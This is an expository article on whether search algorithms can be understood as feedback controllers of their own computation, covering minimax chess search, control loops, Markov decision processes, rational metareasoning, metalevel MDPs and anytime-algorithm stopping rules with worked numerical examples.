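# Search algorithms as controllers of their own computation

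## What search and feedback control are, and why one might be the other

A search algorithm solves a problem by examining possible answers and returning a good one. Chess programs and route planners work this way. Feedback control keeps a quantity, such as a temperature or a speed, near a desired value by measuring it and correcting the difference. Computer scientists mostly study search, while engineers mostly study feedback control.

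There are usually far more possible answers than a computer can examine, so besides judging answers, a search algorithm must choose at every step which one to examine next, and must decide when to stop. Each of these decisions takes time and can use what earlier steps found, so a search resembles a controller that steers its own computation. How far the resemblance goes is disputed. A search may simply be a feedback controller that controls computation, or trying several options and keeping the best may be a different kind of activity, which the language of control can describe but not replace.

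### A plain search

A search ends by choosing one of several options, called *candidates*. In a chess program, the candidates are the legal moves in the current position. *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (Shannon, 1950) set out the basic method for comparing them. The program looks some moves ahead, which produces a branching tree of positions, and uses a rough formula to score the positions at the ends of the branches. It assumes that the opponent will always pick the reply that is worst for the program, so a candidate's value is the best score the program can still reach after that reply.

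Suppose White has two moves, A and B, and Black has two replies to each. The positions that follow A score +3 and −2 for White, and those that follow B score +1 and 0. Black would choose the reply with the lower score, so A is worth −2, B is worth 0, and the search returns B.

Real chess trees are too big to search to the end of the game. Hsu's lecture slides, *Shannon's 1950 chess paper* (2013), present Shannon's estimate that a typical position has about 30 legal moves, which gives about 1,000 possibilities for one move by each side and some 10^120 variations over a 40-move game. Shannon distinguished two types of program that limit the search. A "Type A" program examines every continuation to a set depth, while a "Type B" program follows only the lines that look worth following.

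Even in the tiny tree above, the order in which the program examines moves affects how much work it does, though the answer is always B. Suppose it has already calculated that B is worth 0, and the first reply to A that it checks scores −2. A is then worth at most −2, which is worse than B, so the program can skip Black's other reply. If it had started with the reply that scores +3, it would have had to check both.

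The program therefore has two problems to solve. The *object level* is the problem it was given, here whether to play A or B. The *metalevel* is the problem of which computation to do next, for instance which of Black's replies to A to score first, and when to stop. A *computation* here is one unit of work that a search can choose to do, such as scoring a position or extending a branch.

The split is visible in one line of a textbook algorithm. *A Generic Searching Algorithm* (Poole and Mackworth, 2023) describes a search for a path through a graph, which is a set of points joined by links. The algorithm keeps a collection of partial paths, called the frontier. On each round it removes one path and returns it if it ends at the goal. Otherwise, it adds every path that extends the removed one by a single link. Search methods differ only in the line that picks which path to remove, and Poole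 and Mackworth note that this line defines the search strategy. Picking the newest path first gives depth-first search, and picking the oldest first gives breadth-first search. The choice mainly affects efficiency, but when there are several solutions it also determines which is found first, which matters to anyone who needs the best one.

### A plain feedback loop

A thermostat measures the temperature of a room, compares it with the setting on the dial and turns the heater on if the room is too cold. Engineers call the room the *plant*, the system that the controller acts on. The thermometer is the sensor, the heater is the actuator, and the gap between the measured and the desired temperature is the error.

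The thermostat runs in *closed loop*: it chooses each step using the results of earlier ones. A timer that turns the boiler on for an hour every morning runs in *open loop*, because it follows a schedule fixed in advance, whatever the weather. FBSwiki's *Introduction*, from the companion site to a standard control textbook, defines a closed loop as two systems connected in a cycle, so that each influences the other, and an open loop as one where that cycle is broken.

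Boyd, in *Feedback control systems*, a set of lecture notes from Stanford, works out what the cycle buys. An electric heater has to bring a metal plate to 150°F. The plate settles at a temperature

T = T_amb + α(P + D),

where T_amb is the temperature of the surroundings, P the heater's power, D any stray heat, and α the number of degrees the plate gains per watt. The designer expects surroundings at 70°F, no stray heat and one degree per watt. The open-loop solution is therefore to set the power to 80 watts and leave it. If the surroundings are really at 65°F, the plate ends up 5 degrees too cold and stays there.

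The closed-loop version adds a sensor and subtracts from the 80 watts a term proportional to the error, k(T − 150). Solving the two equations together gives

closed-loop error = open-loop error / (1 + αk).

With k = 10, the 5-degree error shrinks to 0.45 degrees. The same correction also reduces the error from 5 watts of stray heat, and if the plate gains only 0.9 degrees per watt, it cuts an error of 8 degrees to less than 1. It works without identifying which of these things has gone wrong. However, Boyd points out that feedback passes sensor errors on to the plate, which cannot happen with a controller that has no sensor.

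This controller's formula turns each measurement into one power level without comparing alternatives. The controller also has a target value known beforehand, which the chess program lacks. Somebody has set the dial to 150, so the error is the difference between 150 and the measurement. Nobody knows in advance what the best chess move will score, so the chess program can't calculate an error this way. Anyone who thinks that search is control needs a broader definition of control than one based on the thermostat.

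### Policies and Markov decision processes

The broader idea of control keeps the sequence of decisions but has no target. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for every state, such as "heater on below 68°F, off otherwise" for a room. A *Markov decision process* (MDP) is a model of sequential choice with states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards. Its core is a function p(s′, r | s, a), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′ and reward r. The state has to include everything about the past that affects the future, because the function takes no other information about the past.

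Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, give the example of a robot that collects empty cans in an office. Its state is its battery level, high or low. It can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or (when the battery is low) go back to recharge. Each can earns a reward of 1, and if the battery runs out and a person has to rescue the robot, the reward is −3. "Search when high, recharge when low" is a closed-loop policy because it depends on the battery reading. "Search three times, then recharge" is an open-loop schedule, and will sometimes leave the robot stranded. In either case, the robot's success is the sum of all its rewards, including the negative ones.

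Reinforcement learning differs from control only in vocabulary. Sutton and Barto say in a footnote that they use "agent", "environment" and "action" instead of the engineers' "controller", "plant" and "control signal" because fewer readers would know the engineering terms. They also allow actions that are "totally mental or computational", such as choosing what to think about. The *metalevel MDP* applies this idea to search. Its states are what the search has learned so far, and its actions are to run a computation or stop.

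### Selection and control

The distinction at the centre of the dispute came out of an argument about the word "optimizer". *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) examines when a trained neural network is itself carrying out optimization. It defines an optimizer as a system that internally searches through a space of options for those that score high on an objective explicitly represented inside the system. A bottle cap is not an optimizer under this definition, because it keeps water in a bottle very well but runs no search. The optimizer is the person who looked through possible designs for one that would hold the water in.

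Demski (2019), in *Selection vs Control*, replied that this definition covers only one of two things that people call optimization. Demski's model case of *selection* is simulated annealing, a standard method for finding good settings of many variables at once. The algorithm constructs a candidate, gets a score for it, constructs another, and goes on like this for many rounds, accepting a worse candidate now and then (less and less often as the run goes on) so as not to get stuck. At the end it outputs one candidate. Demski picks out four marks of such a process:

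1. It can try any candidate in the space, although it seldom has time to try them all.
2. It gets direct feedback on the quality of each candidate it tries, even if that feedback is expensive.
3. The quality of a candidate does not depend on earlier choices.
4. Only the final output matters.

The model case of *control* is a heat-seeking missile. It has sensors and steering, and it flies exactly one path. Its readings along the way are useful, but the flight can be fully evaluated only once it is over. A turn to the left changes which points the missile can still reach. Every turn also counts toward the result, because the missile can't try several flights and keep the best one. *Control vs Selection*, a later essay that builds on Demski's, adds a counterpart for selection, a device that could teleport its owner to any point in space and back, so that the owner could find the target by visiting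 places and comparing them. The same essay mentions building a house by selection, which means considering a few blueprints and building only one.

The two cases also differ in how an observer can measure success. For annealing, the observer can draw random candidates from the same space and count how many the output beats. The missile's alternative flights never took place, so someone must stipulate what else it could have done, and what an unguided flight would look like, before measuring its success.

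Demski describes these as two clusters of cases and says that a precise formal statement is lacking. A controller can also contain a selection process. A chess program in a tournament is a controller, because it cannot take a move back and each move shapes the rest of the game. Between moves, it selects by running a tree search, trying moves on an internal model of the board and discarding nearly all of them without affecting the actual game. Demski considers putting a search inside a controller the best known way to make a powerful one. The thermostat has no such search, and Demski adds that the guided missile probably doesn't either.

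### The controller inside the search

A search can also contain a controller, which suggests that search might itself be control. A powerful search is good at choosing what to evaluate next, given the results so far. Demski calls this ability "controller-style smarts". Every choice matters, because every evaluation uses processing power and can't be undone. The controller also has its own narrow target, which is to quickly find whatever the search is looking for.

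"No going back" means that a search cannot recover time it has already used. A tree search can still abandon one branch and return to another. In the example with moves A and B, a program that scores the +3 reply first can score the other one afterwards and will get the right answer, but it will have done work that a luckier or better-informed order would have avoided.

The parts of an engineer's control system fit this case fairly well. The plant is the stored results, meaning the half-built tree and its scores. The actuator is the step that launches the next evaluation, and the sensor reading is the returned score. The policy is the rule that fills the one line Poole and Mackworth leave open. Even simulated annealing, the model case of selection, contains such a controller, since it usually makes each new candidate by slightly changing the current one. Demski interprets local search in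 general this way, as an algorithm that could evaluate any candidate but restricts itself to nearby ones because this may save effort.

The controller has more work to do when evaluating a candidate takes more resources, because each choice of what to test matters more. If evaluations took no resources, the search could check every candidate and output the best, and there would be nothing to steer. If they took infinite resources, the process could not test anything and would have to output one candidate untested. Demski agrees that it would then be purely a control process. Most practical searches lie somewhere between these extremes. When evaluations take a lot of resources, it can even be worth building a model of how scores vary across the space and searching within that model to plan the next test. The controller inside the search then contains a search itself.

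### Two readings of the reduction claim

The *reduction claim* is that explicit search is nothing more than feedback control applied to computation. It has a weak and a strong reading, and an argument for the weak one can easily be mistaken for an argument for the strong one.

On the weak reading, every search can be described as control. For any search, one can write down a set of states (the results so far), a set of actions (the possible computations, and stopping) and a policy that produces the same computations in the same order. Even a Type A chess program that works through every continuation in a set order has a policy, which ignores the scores until the end. If open-loop control counts, the weak reading is true of almost any procedure that runs in steps, including long division. If only closed-loop control counts, the weak reading is more informative, but it covers only searches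 that adjust to their results, like the program that skipped Black's second reply.

On the strong reading, such a description also leaves nothing about selection to explain. Demski's four marks would then have to follow from ordinary facts about a controller, its plant and its costs. Whether they do depends on what the description has to contain. In the chess case, the plant holds candidates with scores attached, the controller can try a candidate without committing to it, and the action "stop" triggers a comparison that returns the highest-scoring one. A defender of the strong reading has to treat these as ordinary features of a particular plant, like the number of degrees a metal plate gains per watt. An opponent will answer that they are selection under another name. Both sides can accept that some search controls its computation well, or even perfectly, so showing this does not settle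 the disagreement.

There are three possible positions. The first is that search is control, and comparing candidates is the form control takes when the system being controlled is a computation. The second is that selection is distinct from control. One commenter on Demski's essay argues that a selection process optimizes variables in a model, which may not correspond to anything real, while a controller acts directly on its surroundings. The third, which Demski raises near the end of the essay, is that selection and control are two descriptions of one process, and which to use depends on what the analyst wants to know.

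## Choosing the next computation as a sequential decision problem

The best support for the view that search is control comes from rational metareasoning, a line of AI research that treats choosing the next computation as a decision like any other. A program should run a computation if the likely improvement in its final choice is worth more than the time and other resources the computation uses. Russell and Wefald (1989), in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, treat search steps as "decisions in the same sense as actions in the world". If they are right, choosing search steps is the same kind of problem as controlling the can-collecting robot, and methods that find a good policy for the robot should also work for search.

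### From the price of a fact to the price of a calculation

The theory grew out of a question about business decisions. In *Information Value Theory* (1966), Ronald Howard asked how much a decision-maker should pay to learn a fact before acting. His example is a construction company making a sealed bid for a contract that goes to the lowest bidder. As an illustration, suppose the work would cost the company 100, and the lowest rival bid is equally likely to be 120 or 160. A bid just under 120 is certain to win and earns 20. A bid just under 160 wins half the time and earns 60 if it wins, an average of 30, so the company should bid high. If the company knew the rival bid, it could always bid just under it and would earn 20 or 60, an average of 40. Knowing the rival bid is therefore worth 10, the difference between the best average profit with that information and without it. Information is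 worth nothing if the company would make the same bid whatever it learned.

In 1968, J. E. Matheson noted that choosing what to calculate is itself a decision problem, in which the benefits of a calculation are weighed against the resources it uses. The same year, the statistician I. J. Good independently proposed using this approach to choose which lines a chess program examines. *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources* (Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman, 1989) credits Good with distinguishing two standards of rationality. Type I rationality is reasoning that agrees with decision theory, however long it takes, while type II rationality also takes into account the time and other resources the reasoning uses. By the type II standard, a chess player who settles for a decent move can be more rational than one who finds a better move but runs out of time.

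A chess program already has the rules and the position, and everything it could calculate follows from them, so calculation does not bring in outside information as spying does. The theory therefore treats the program as uncertain about the results of calculations it has not yet run.

Horvitz and colleagues illustrate this with a medical program. A 75-year-old woman in intensive care suddenly has trouble breathing, and the program must recommend whether to put her on a ventilator. Its network of medical probabilities implies an exact probability that she is in respiratory failure, but calculating it takes time. Until the calculation finishes, the program has only a distribution over the possible results. If it must act at once, it should recommend the ventilator if the mean of that distribution is above a threshold. The threshold depends on how bad the two possible mistakes are. A needless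 ventilator can mean a long hospital stay and a risk of pneumonia, while untreated failure can stop her heart. More calculation can help only if it might move the mean across the threshold. Horvitz and colleagues define the *expected value of computation* as the expected improvement in the decision minus the harm from calculating longer, which here comes mostly from delay.

### The value of a computation

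Russell and Wefald turned this principle into a method for controlling search. Liu (1999), in *Rational Metareasoning, Chapter 3*, summarises the version in their 1991 book, *Do the Right Thing*. At any moment the program has a current best action, α. If it runs a computation S and then acts, it may choose a different action, α_S. The value of the computation is

V(S) = [U(α_S) − U(α)] − TC(|S|),

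where U is the utility of an action, |S| is the time the computation takes, and TC is the cost of that time. The part in square brackets is the benefit, which is zero if the program ends up choosing the same action as before.

The program can't know α_S in advance, so it has to work with an expected value. Russell (1990), in *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control*, a follow-up to the 1989 paper, gives the formula for games. Suppose the best move so far has an estimated value a, and the program is considering a computation about a different move. If p(x) is the probability density of that other move's estimated value after the computation, the expected benefit is

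∫ (x − a) p(x) dx, integrated from a to infinity.

Outcomes that leave the rival's estimate below a, the best move's current estimate, add nothing to the expected benefit because the program would keep its present choice. For example, suppose the best move has an estimated value of 0.5 and a rival has 0.3. If a computation has a one-in-four chance of raising the rival's estimate to 0.7, and no other outcome would put the rival ahead, its expected benefit is 0.25 × (0.7 − 0.5) = 0.05. The computation is worth running if this benefit exceeds the utility lost by running it. A similar formula covers computations about the best move itself, which help when they lower its estimate below the runner-up's.

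The exact value of a computation also depends on what the program might compute afterwards. Russell and Wefald avoid this by valuing each computation as if the program will act immediately after it, which is the *single-step assumption*. The assumption gives the wrong answer when it takes two computations to change the program's choice, and Russell and Wefald show that it is untenable in general. A further assumption, *subtree independence*, is that each computation changes the estimate of only one available move, so the program has to predict only one new value. This fails when two orders of moves lead to the same position, because work on one branch then gives information about the other.

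The formula also applies the same penalty for time whichever action the program finally takes. Liu notes that this is an idealisation, and the ventilator case shows how it can fail. In the model that Horvitz and colleagues use, delay harms the patient if she is in respiratory failure but makes no difference if she doesn't need treatment, so the harm from delay depends on her condition, which the program is still trying to determine.

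### Othello and path-finding

Russell and Wefald's Othello program, MGSS*, repeatedly runs the computation with the highest expected value after subtracting a penalty for the time it takes. When no computation has a positive net value, the program plays the move that looks best. This is a closed loop because each result changes the estimates, and therefore the values of the remaining computations.

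Russell and Wefald tested MGSS* against a program using alpha-beta search, the standard method of skipping branches that cannot affect the choice of move. Both programs scored positions with the same formula. They report that MGSS* soundly beat alpha-beta while expanding far fewer nodes (positions in the search tree).

Each computation in MGSS* generated every position that could follow from a given one. Russell changed the program to generate these positions one at a time, so that it could stop partway through. Against an alpha-beta search two moves deep, the new version won 8 games and lost 8, using 9,280 nodes to its opponent's 44,866. Against a search six moves deep, it won 6 and lost 2, using 76,371 nodes to 4,640,323, about one-sixtieth as many. So few games are weak evidence of which program was stronger, and Russell had adjusted the penalty for using time so that the new program would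 play at least as well as alpha-beta. The difference in nodes is too large to be luck, but node counts don't include the computation used to decide which node to examine.

Russell's analysis also explains why skipping branches is a good idea. In the earlier chess example, move B is worth 0, so the integral for move A starts at 0. Once one reply to A has scored −2, A can be worth at most −2, so scoring the other reply has no benefit and isn't worth any time. Russell calls a node irrelevant when no change in its value could change which move looks best, and derives quick tests for such nodes from the value formula. Alpha-beta programmers had found their skipping rules by other arguments. In Russell's account, the rules follow from a principle about when computation is worthwhile, which gives the reduction claim some explanatory force.

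The same principle leads to less familiar recommendations in path-finding, as Prasangsit (1999) describes in *Do the Right Thing*, in a summary of another chapter of the book. The program must choose its next step toward a goal, and it estimates the total cost of each route by adding the known cost of the first part to a guess about the rest. The guesses are optimistic and consistent with each other, so looking further ahead can raise an estimate but never lower it.

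Suppose that step X has the lowest estimated cost and step Y the second lowest. Searching further beyond Y can only raise Y's estimate, which would leave X as the choice. Only work on X can change the decision, so the program should try to show that X is worse than it seems. To do that, it has to raise the estimate of every route through X that is now below Y's. If even one of these estimates stays below Y's, X remains the best step and the work on the other routes has not affected the decision. The program should therefore start with the route whose estimate is least likely to rise enough, a rule called hardest-first search in Prasangsit's summary.

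Russell and Wefald's DTA* algorithm combines this rule with a stopping test that ends the search when no further expansion is worth the computation it takes. Prasangsit lists comparisons of DTA* with SRTA*, which lacks this decision-theoretic control, in the 15-puzzle (a sliding-tile game), robot path planning and computer vision.

### The metalevel MDP

These programs valued one computation at a time. Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012), in *Selecting Computations*, wrote down the whole sequence of choices as a single problem, the metalevel MDP. It starts with a set of candidates whose utilities are unknown, a set of computations whose results give evidence about those utilities, and probabilities that link the two. The parts of the MDP are then:

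- **States:** the sequence of results obtained so far, which is empty at the start, plus a final state for when the program has stopped.
- **Actions:** run one of the computations that are still available, or stop.
- **Transitions:** running a computation adds its result to the sequence. The probability of each possible result comes from the program's own model, given the results it already has.
- **Rewards:** each computation costs c, so its reward is −c. Stopping in state s pays max_i μ_i(s), where μ_i(s) is the expected utility of candidate i given the results in s.

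The reward for stopping is the highest posterior mean, max_i μ_i(s). This reward includes a comparison between candidates, which matters to anyone who thinks selection is distinct from control. A computation has the same cost c whether it examines a good candidate or a bad one, whereas each pull of a bad slot machine loses money. The constant c is a simplification. If the program had a deadline, its state would also have to include the time or budget already used.

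The value of a policy works out as

V = E[max_i μ_i(S_N) − cN],

where N is the number of computations the policy runs before stopping, S_N is the state in which it stops, and E is the average over all the results it might see. The program therefore has to balance the quality of its final choice against the cost of all its thinking.

### An example with two candidates

Suppose a game-playing program has two candidate moves. The safe move is worth 0.5 for certain. The uncertain move is worth its winning frequency, which could be anything between 0 and 1 with equal probability. For a cost of 0.01, the program can simulate a game that starts with the uncertain move and see whether it wins. After s wins and f losses, the posterior mean of the uncertain move is

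μ = (s + 1) / (s + f + 2),

and this is also the probability that the next simulation will be a win. The state is just the pair (s, f), since the order of the results makes no difference.

At the start μ is 1/2, so both moves look equally good and stopping gives an expected payoff of 0.5. One simulation is equally likely to produce a win, which raises μ to 2/3, or a loss, which lowers it to 1/3. After a win the program would play the uncertain move, and after a loss it would play the safe one. Its average payoff is therefore (0.667 + 0.5)/2 = 0.583, a gain of 0.083 before subtracting 0.01 for the simulation. All of the gain comes from choosing after seeing the result, since μ still averages 1/2 over the two outcomes.

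Now suppose the first simulation was a win, so μ is 2/3. A second win would raise μ to 3/4, and a loss would lower it to 1/2, the value of the safe move. Switching to the safe move would not be an improvement in either case, so one more simulation gains nothing and costs 0.01.

Two more simulations could change the choice, because two losses would lower μ to 2/5. The probability of two losses is 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6, and switching to the safe move would then gain 0.1, so the expected gain is 0.0167. If the program commits to both simulations in advance, it gives up 0.02 to run them, which is more than it expects to gain.

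However, the second of these simulations is useful only if the first is a loss. After another win, a loss would still leave μ at 3/5, and the program would play the uncertain move anyway. It can therefore simulate once, and simulate again only after a loss. This plan has the same expected gain of 0.0167, but it runs the second simulation only one time in three, so its expected cost is 0.01 + 0.0033 = 0.0133, slightly less than the gain.

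| Plan after one win | Expected gain | Expected cost | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One more simulation | 0 | 0.01 | −0.01 |
| Two more, fixed in advance | 0.0167 | 0.02 | −0.0033 |
| Three more, fixed in advance | 0.0167 | 0.03 | −0.0133 |
| Four more, fixed in advance | 0.0238 | 0.04 | −0.0162 |
| One more, then another only after a loss | 0.0167 | 0.0133 | +0.0033 |

Longer fixed schedules also lower the expected payoff. Five simulations subtract 0.05 from it, and at this point even learning the exact winning frequency would add only about 0.042. The closed-loop plan therefore gains from continuing here, while every open-loop plan to continue loses.

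This result depends on the penalty per simulation. In this example, the plan with feedback always achieves the same gain as the fixed plan of two simulations, but with fewer simulations on average. Both plans are worthwhile when the penalty is below about 0.0083, and neither is when it is above 0.0125. Feedback determines whether the program should keep computing at all only when the penalty is between those values.

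### Why the myopic policy stops too early

A program that uses the single-step assumption follows what Hay and colleagues call the *myopic policy*: at each step, it does whatever would be best if at most one more computation were possible. In this example, the myopic policy always runs exactly one simulation. It stops after a first win because no single further simulation could improve its choice, and after a first loss because a win on the next simulation would only bring μ back to 1/2.

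Hay and colleagues prove that if the myopic policy would run a computation in a given state, the optimal policy would not stop there either, though it might run a different computation. The myopic policy can stop when the optimal policy would continue, as it does in the state after one win. But if the myopic policy would stop in the current state and in every state the program could reach from it, the optimal policy would stop too.

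That last result limits how many simulations the optimal policy can run in the example. After n simulations, one more can gain at most 0.25/(n + 3), because each new result moves μ less than earlier ones could. With n = 0 this is the 0.083 found above. With n = 22 it is 0.01, the same as the amount deducted for each simulation. Since n can only increase, no single simulation after that can gain more than is deducted for it, so the optimal policy never runs more than 22. If the deduction is c, the limit is 1/(4c) − 3. Only 276 pairs of wins and losses total 22 or less, so a programmer can list them all and find the optimal policy by working backward from the pairs that total 22, a standard way to solve MDPs.

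A more general theorem limits the average number of computations, for any set of candidates:

E[N] ≤ (1/c) × (E[max_i U_i] − max_i μ_i(s)).

The part in brackets is the value of perfect information, the amount Howard's company would pay a completely reliable spy. Computing can't improve the choice by more than this. The optimal policy must do at least as well as stopping at once, so the expected utility it gives up by computing can't exceed this amount. In the example, a program that knew the exact winning frequency would average 0.625 instead of 0.5. The difference is 0.125, so the optimal policy runs at most 12.5 simulations on average.

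Even an optimal policy can run so many simulations that their total penalty exceeds the value of the decision, as Hay and colleagues show with a simple example. Suppose the uncertain move wins either one-third or two-thirds of the time, with equal probability, and the safe move is still worth 0.5. The choice to continue then depends only on the number of wins minus the number of losses. If the penalty for each simulation is small enough, the optimal policy continues as long as this difference is −1, 0 or 1. When the difference returns to 0, the two win rates are equally likely again, as they were at the start. Past penalties are the same whatever the program does next, so if simulating was worthwhile at the start, it is worthwhile again. Alternating wins and losses could keep the program simulating for any length of time, although long runs are very unlikely and the policy is certain to stop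 eventually.

Optimal policies are often impractical to compute. *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems* (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2003) proves hardness results for three settings. Hay and colleagues therefore propose a compromise, the *blinkered policy*, for problems where each computation gives information about only one candidate. It can plan many computations ahead, but each plan includes computations on only one candidate. When only one candidate is uncertain, as in the example, the blinkered policy is still optimal.

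They tested it on problems with 25 uncertain candidates, averaging over 1,000 trials at each of many penalties per simulation. They measured how far the chosen candidate fell short of the best one and added the total penalty for the simulations. The blinkered policy clearly did best. The myopic policy stopped improving as the penalty shrank, because it soon stopped simulating when no single simulation could change its choice. The single-step assumption was good enough for a strong Othello program, so how much harm it does depends on how often one computation can settle a choice by itself.

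### What the controller controls

In the metalevel MDP, the plant, or controlled system, is the program's own state of information. *Suboptimal Heuristic Search* (Ruml, 2022), a set of lecture slides, presents search algorithms this way. One slide shows an ordinary AI agent that acts on the world and senses it, and the next shows a search algorithm as an agent that acts by expanding a node and senses the new nodes and their estimated costs.

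The controller can't consider each candidate separately. Hay and colleagues show this with three candidates. The first is equally likely to be worth −1.5 or 1.5, the second is equally likely to be worth 0.25 or 1.75, and the third has a known value. The program can find out exactly what either uncertain candidate is worth, but each check subtracts 0.2 from its payoff. If the third candidate is worth 0, the best plan is to check the first candidate first, which gives an expected net payoff of 1.05, against 1.01 for starting with the second. If the third is worth 1, starting with the second is better, giving 1.20 against 1.14, even though neither uncertain candidate has changed. The value of a computation about one candidate therefore depends on the other candidates, and the controller has to take them all into account.

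The formalism shows that, given a set of candidates, a probability model and a cost of computation, choosing computations is a control problem whose plant is the agent's own state of information. Each computation uses resources that the program can't recover and changes the state from which the program must continue, and the example shows that the best policy may need feedback. This supports the weak reading of the reduction claim in its closed-loop form. The strong reading needs more support, because the metalevel MDP takes the candidates and the comparison between them as given.

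Unlike with a room or a metal plate, the controller knows this plant's state exactly, because the state is the list of results it has received. There is therefore none of the sensor error Boyd warns about. But the controller's model of how the plant will respond comes from the program's own beliefs, which may be wrong. Boyd's heater corrects for a wrong model because its sensor keeps measuring the plate whether or not anyone expects an error, while a search program gets a measurement only when it chooses to run a computation. If the program starts out wrongly certain that the uncertain move always loses, it will calculate that simulating has no value and stop at once, so it will never get a result that could correct the mistake.

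A program can also learn its metalevel policy from experience. In the doctoral thesis *Principles of Metalevel Control*, Hay applied reinforcement learning to a program that plays the board game Hex by simulating games. The policy took the search's internal state as input and chose the next computation. Hay started it from UCT, a widely used hand-designed rule for steering such simulations, and the learned policies outperformed UCT when the program could run only a few computations.

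## Deciding when to stop thinking

The metalevel MDP treats every computation as a separate choice. Many programs can't control each computation because they rely on an existing planner or optimizer whose inner steps nobody wants to rewrite. The main decision left is when to stop the algorithm and use its answer. The program may stop on a schedule or in response to the algorithm's progress. If the world changes while the program is computing, the decision affects more than how much computation the program uses.

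### Algorithms that always have an answer

Dean and Boddy (1988), in *An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning*, describe a robot beside a conveyor belt. A partition hides part of the belt, and someone behind it puts objects on the belt at irregular intervals. The robot has to classify each object after it comes into view and before it reaches the end of the belt. The longer the robot analyses an image, the more likely it is to be right, but the time available varies. A procedure that always needs three seconds gives no answer when there are only two, and no better answer when there are ten.

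Dean and Boddy therefore proposed what they called *anytime algorithms*. The robot can suspend and resume these algorithms with almost no overhead, they return some answer whenever it stops them, and their answers improve in a regular way with time. Many familiar methods are anytime algorithms or nearly so. A chess program can search one move ahead, then two, then three, and keep the best move from the deepest search it has finished. A route planner can start with any tour of a set of cities and keep making changes that shorten it.

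Some algorithms, called *contract algorithms*, need to know their running time before they start, and may have nothing useful to return if they stop early. *Contract Scheduling with Distributional and Multiple Advice* (2024) describes a general method, which Russell and Zilberstein found in 1991, for turning a contract algorithm into an *interruptible* one, which can be stopped at any time. The program runs the algorithm repeatedly, with a longer running time each time, and when interrupted, it returns the answer from the longest run it has finished.

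Doubling the contract each time works well. For example, with runs of 1, 2, 4 and 8 seconds, the worst moment for an interruption is just before the 8-second run ends. The user has then waited 15 seconds, but the longest finished run lasted only 4, a ratio of 3.75. With later runs, the worst ratio approaches 4 but never reaches it. If each run is b times as long as the one before, the worst ratio approaches b²/(b − 1), which is smallest when b is 2. Tripling the contract each time gives 4.5, and so does lengthening it by half. No schedule can guarantee a ratio below 4, and *Decision-Theoretic Approaches for Improved Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2025) adds that under very mild assumptions only doubling schedules achieve 4.

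The guarantee concerns time, so the loss in quality may be small if the last three-quarters of the time would have improved the answer only slightly. The schedule is open-loop, meaning that its run lengths do not depend on what earlier runs found, and it works even when the deadline is completely unknown.

### Scheduling thought in advance

A program can better decide when to stop if it has a *performance profile*, which gives the expected quality of an algorithm's answer as a function of its running time. Programmers usually estimate the profile by running the algorithm on many sample problems. Dean and Boddy used such profiles for *deliberation scheduling*, which divides a robot's thinking time among several expected events.

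Suppose two objects are on the belt. Object A will reach the end in 4 seconds and object B in 6. Thinking about A earns 3 points a second for the first two seconds and 1 point a second after that. Thinking about B earns 4 points a second for the first two seconds, 2 points a second for the next two, and nothing after that.

The method works backward from the last event, as Schut and Wooldridge (2001) explain in *The control of reasoning in resource-bounded agents*. Thinking about A is useless once it has gone past, so the last 2 seconds go to B and earn 8 points. The robot gives the remaining 4 seconds to whichever object offers the higher rate. A gets two of them, at 3 points each. A's rate then drops to 1, while B, which already has two seconds, still offers 2, so B gets the other two. The total is 18 points. A robot that always thought about the nearest object would earn only 16. When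 the robot carries out the schedule, it does all its thinking about A first.

Boddy and Dean later proved that this method is optimal when returns diminish, meaning that a profile never gets steeper over time. If B's profile were flat for a second and then rose sharply, a rule based on the current rate could miss the rise.

The robot draws up a new schedule whenever it predicts a new event, so it responds to news from the belt. It does not respond to news from its own thinking. If the analysis of A succeeds in half a second, or gets nowhere, A still receives its two seconds. Hansen and Zilberstein (2001), in *Monitoring and control of anytime algorithms*, call this *fixed allocation*. For a single algorithm, the best fixed running time is

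t* = argmax_t Σ_i Pr(q_i | t) U(q_i, t),

where Pr(q_i | t) is the probability of an answer of quality q_i after time t, and U(q_i, t) is the utility of having that answer at that time. Fixed allocation works well when the algorithm's progress and the urgency of the answer are both predictable. Hansen and Zilberstein note that progress in AI problem-solving often varies a good deal.

### Watching for progress

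Suppose a program has an answer of quality 0.5, and each further step of computation subtracts 0.1 from the value of the final answer. The first step has an even chance of raising the quality to 0.7, in which case the next step will raise it to 1.0. Otherwise the quality stays at 0.5 no matter how many more steps the program takes. The program can commit to a number of steps in advance, or it can check the answer after the first step and stop if the quality hasn't improved.

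| Plan | Net result if it improves | Net result if it stalls | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steps | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| One step | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.50 |
| Two steps | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.55 |
| One step, then another unless stalled | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.60 |

The closed-loop plan scores 0.05 higher than the best open-loop plan. It reaches the same final quality as the two-step plan in every case and skips one useless step in half of them. If looking at the answer lowers the score by more than 0.05, the program should run both steps without looking.

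The gain from checking progress depends on the penalty for each step. When the penalty is 0.01, the gain is only 0.005, because a wasted step hardly matters. The gain is largest, 0.0625, when the penalty is 0.125, where the two-step plan and not thinking at all are equally good. Above about 0.167, the program should not start thinking, so there is no progress to check.

Monitoring also helps only if the program uses the results well. The myopic rule, which considers only the next step, fails here. The first step raises the expected quality from 0.5 to 0.6 but carries a penalty of 0.1, so the expected net gain is zero. The rule therefore stops the program immediately, with a net value of 0.5, which is worse than running two steps without any monitoring.

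If checking the myopic rule takes negligible time, the rule is optimal whenever a step that isn't worthwhile now never becomes worthwhile later, as in the theorem by Hay and colleagues. Hansen and Zilberstein show that this holds when the expected improvement shrinks as the answer gets better and time never becomes less valuable. The example breaks the condition because the expected improvement grows from 0.1 at the start to 0.3 after a success.

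Their remedy is to treat stopping as a sequence of decisions and solve it by dynamic programming, which works backward from the last possible step. The program needs a *dynamic performance profile*, Pr(q_j | q_i, Δt), the probability of reaching quality q_j after a further time Δt when the current quality is q_i. The value of being at quality q_i at time t is then the larger of two numbers:

- **Stop:** U(q_i, t)
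- **Continue:** Σ_j Pr(q_j | q_i, Δt) V(q_j, t + Δt)

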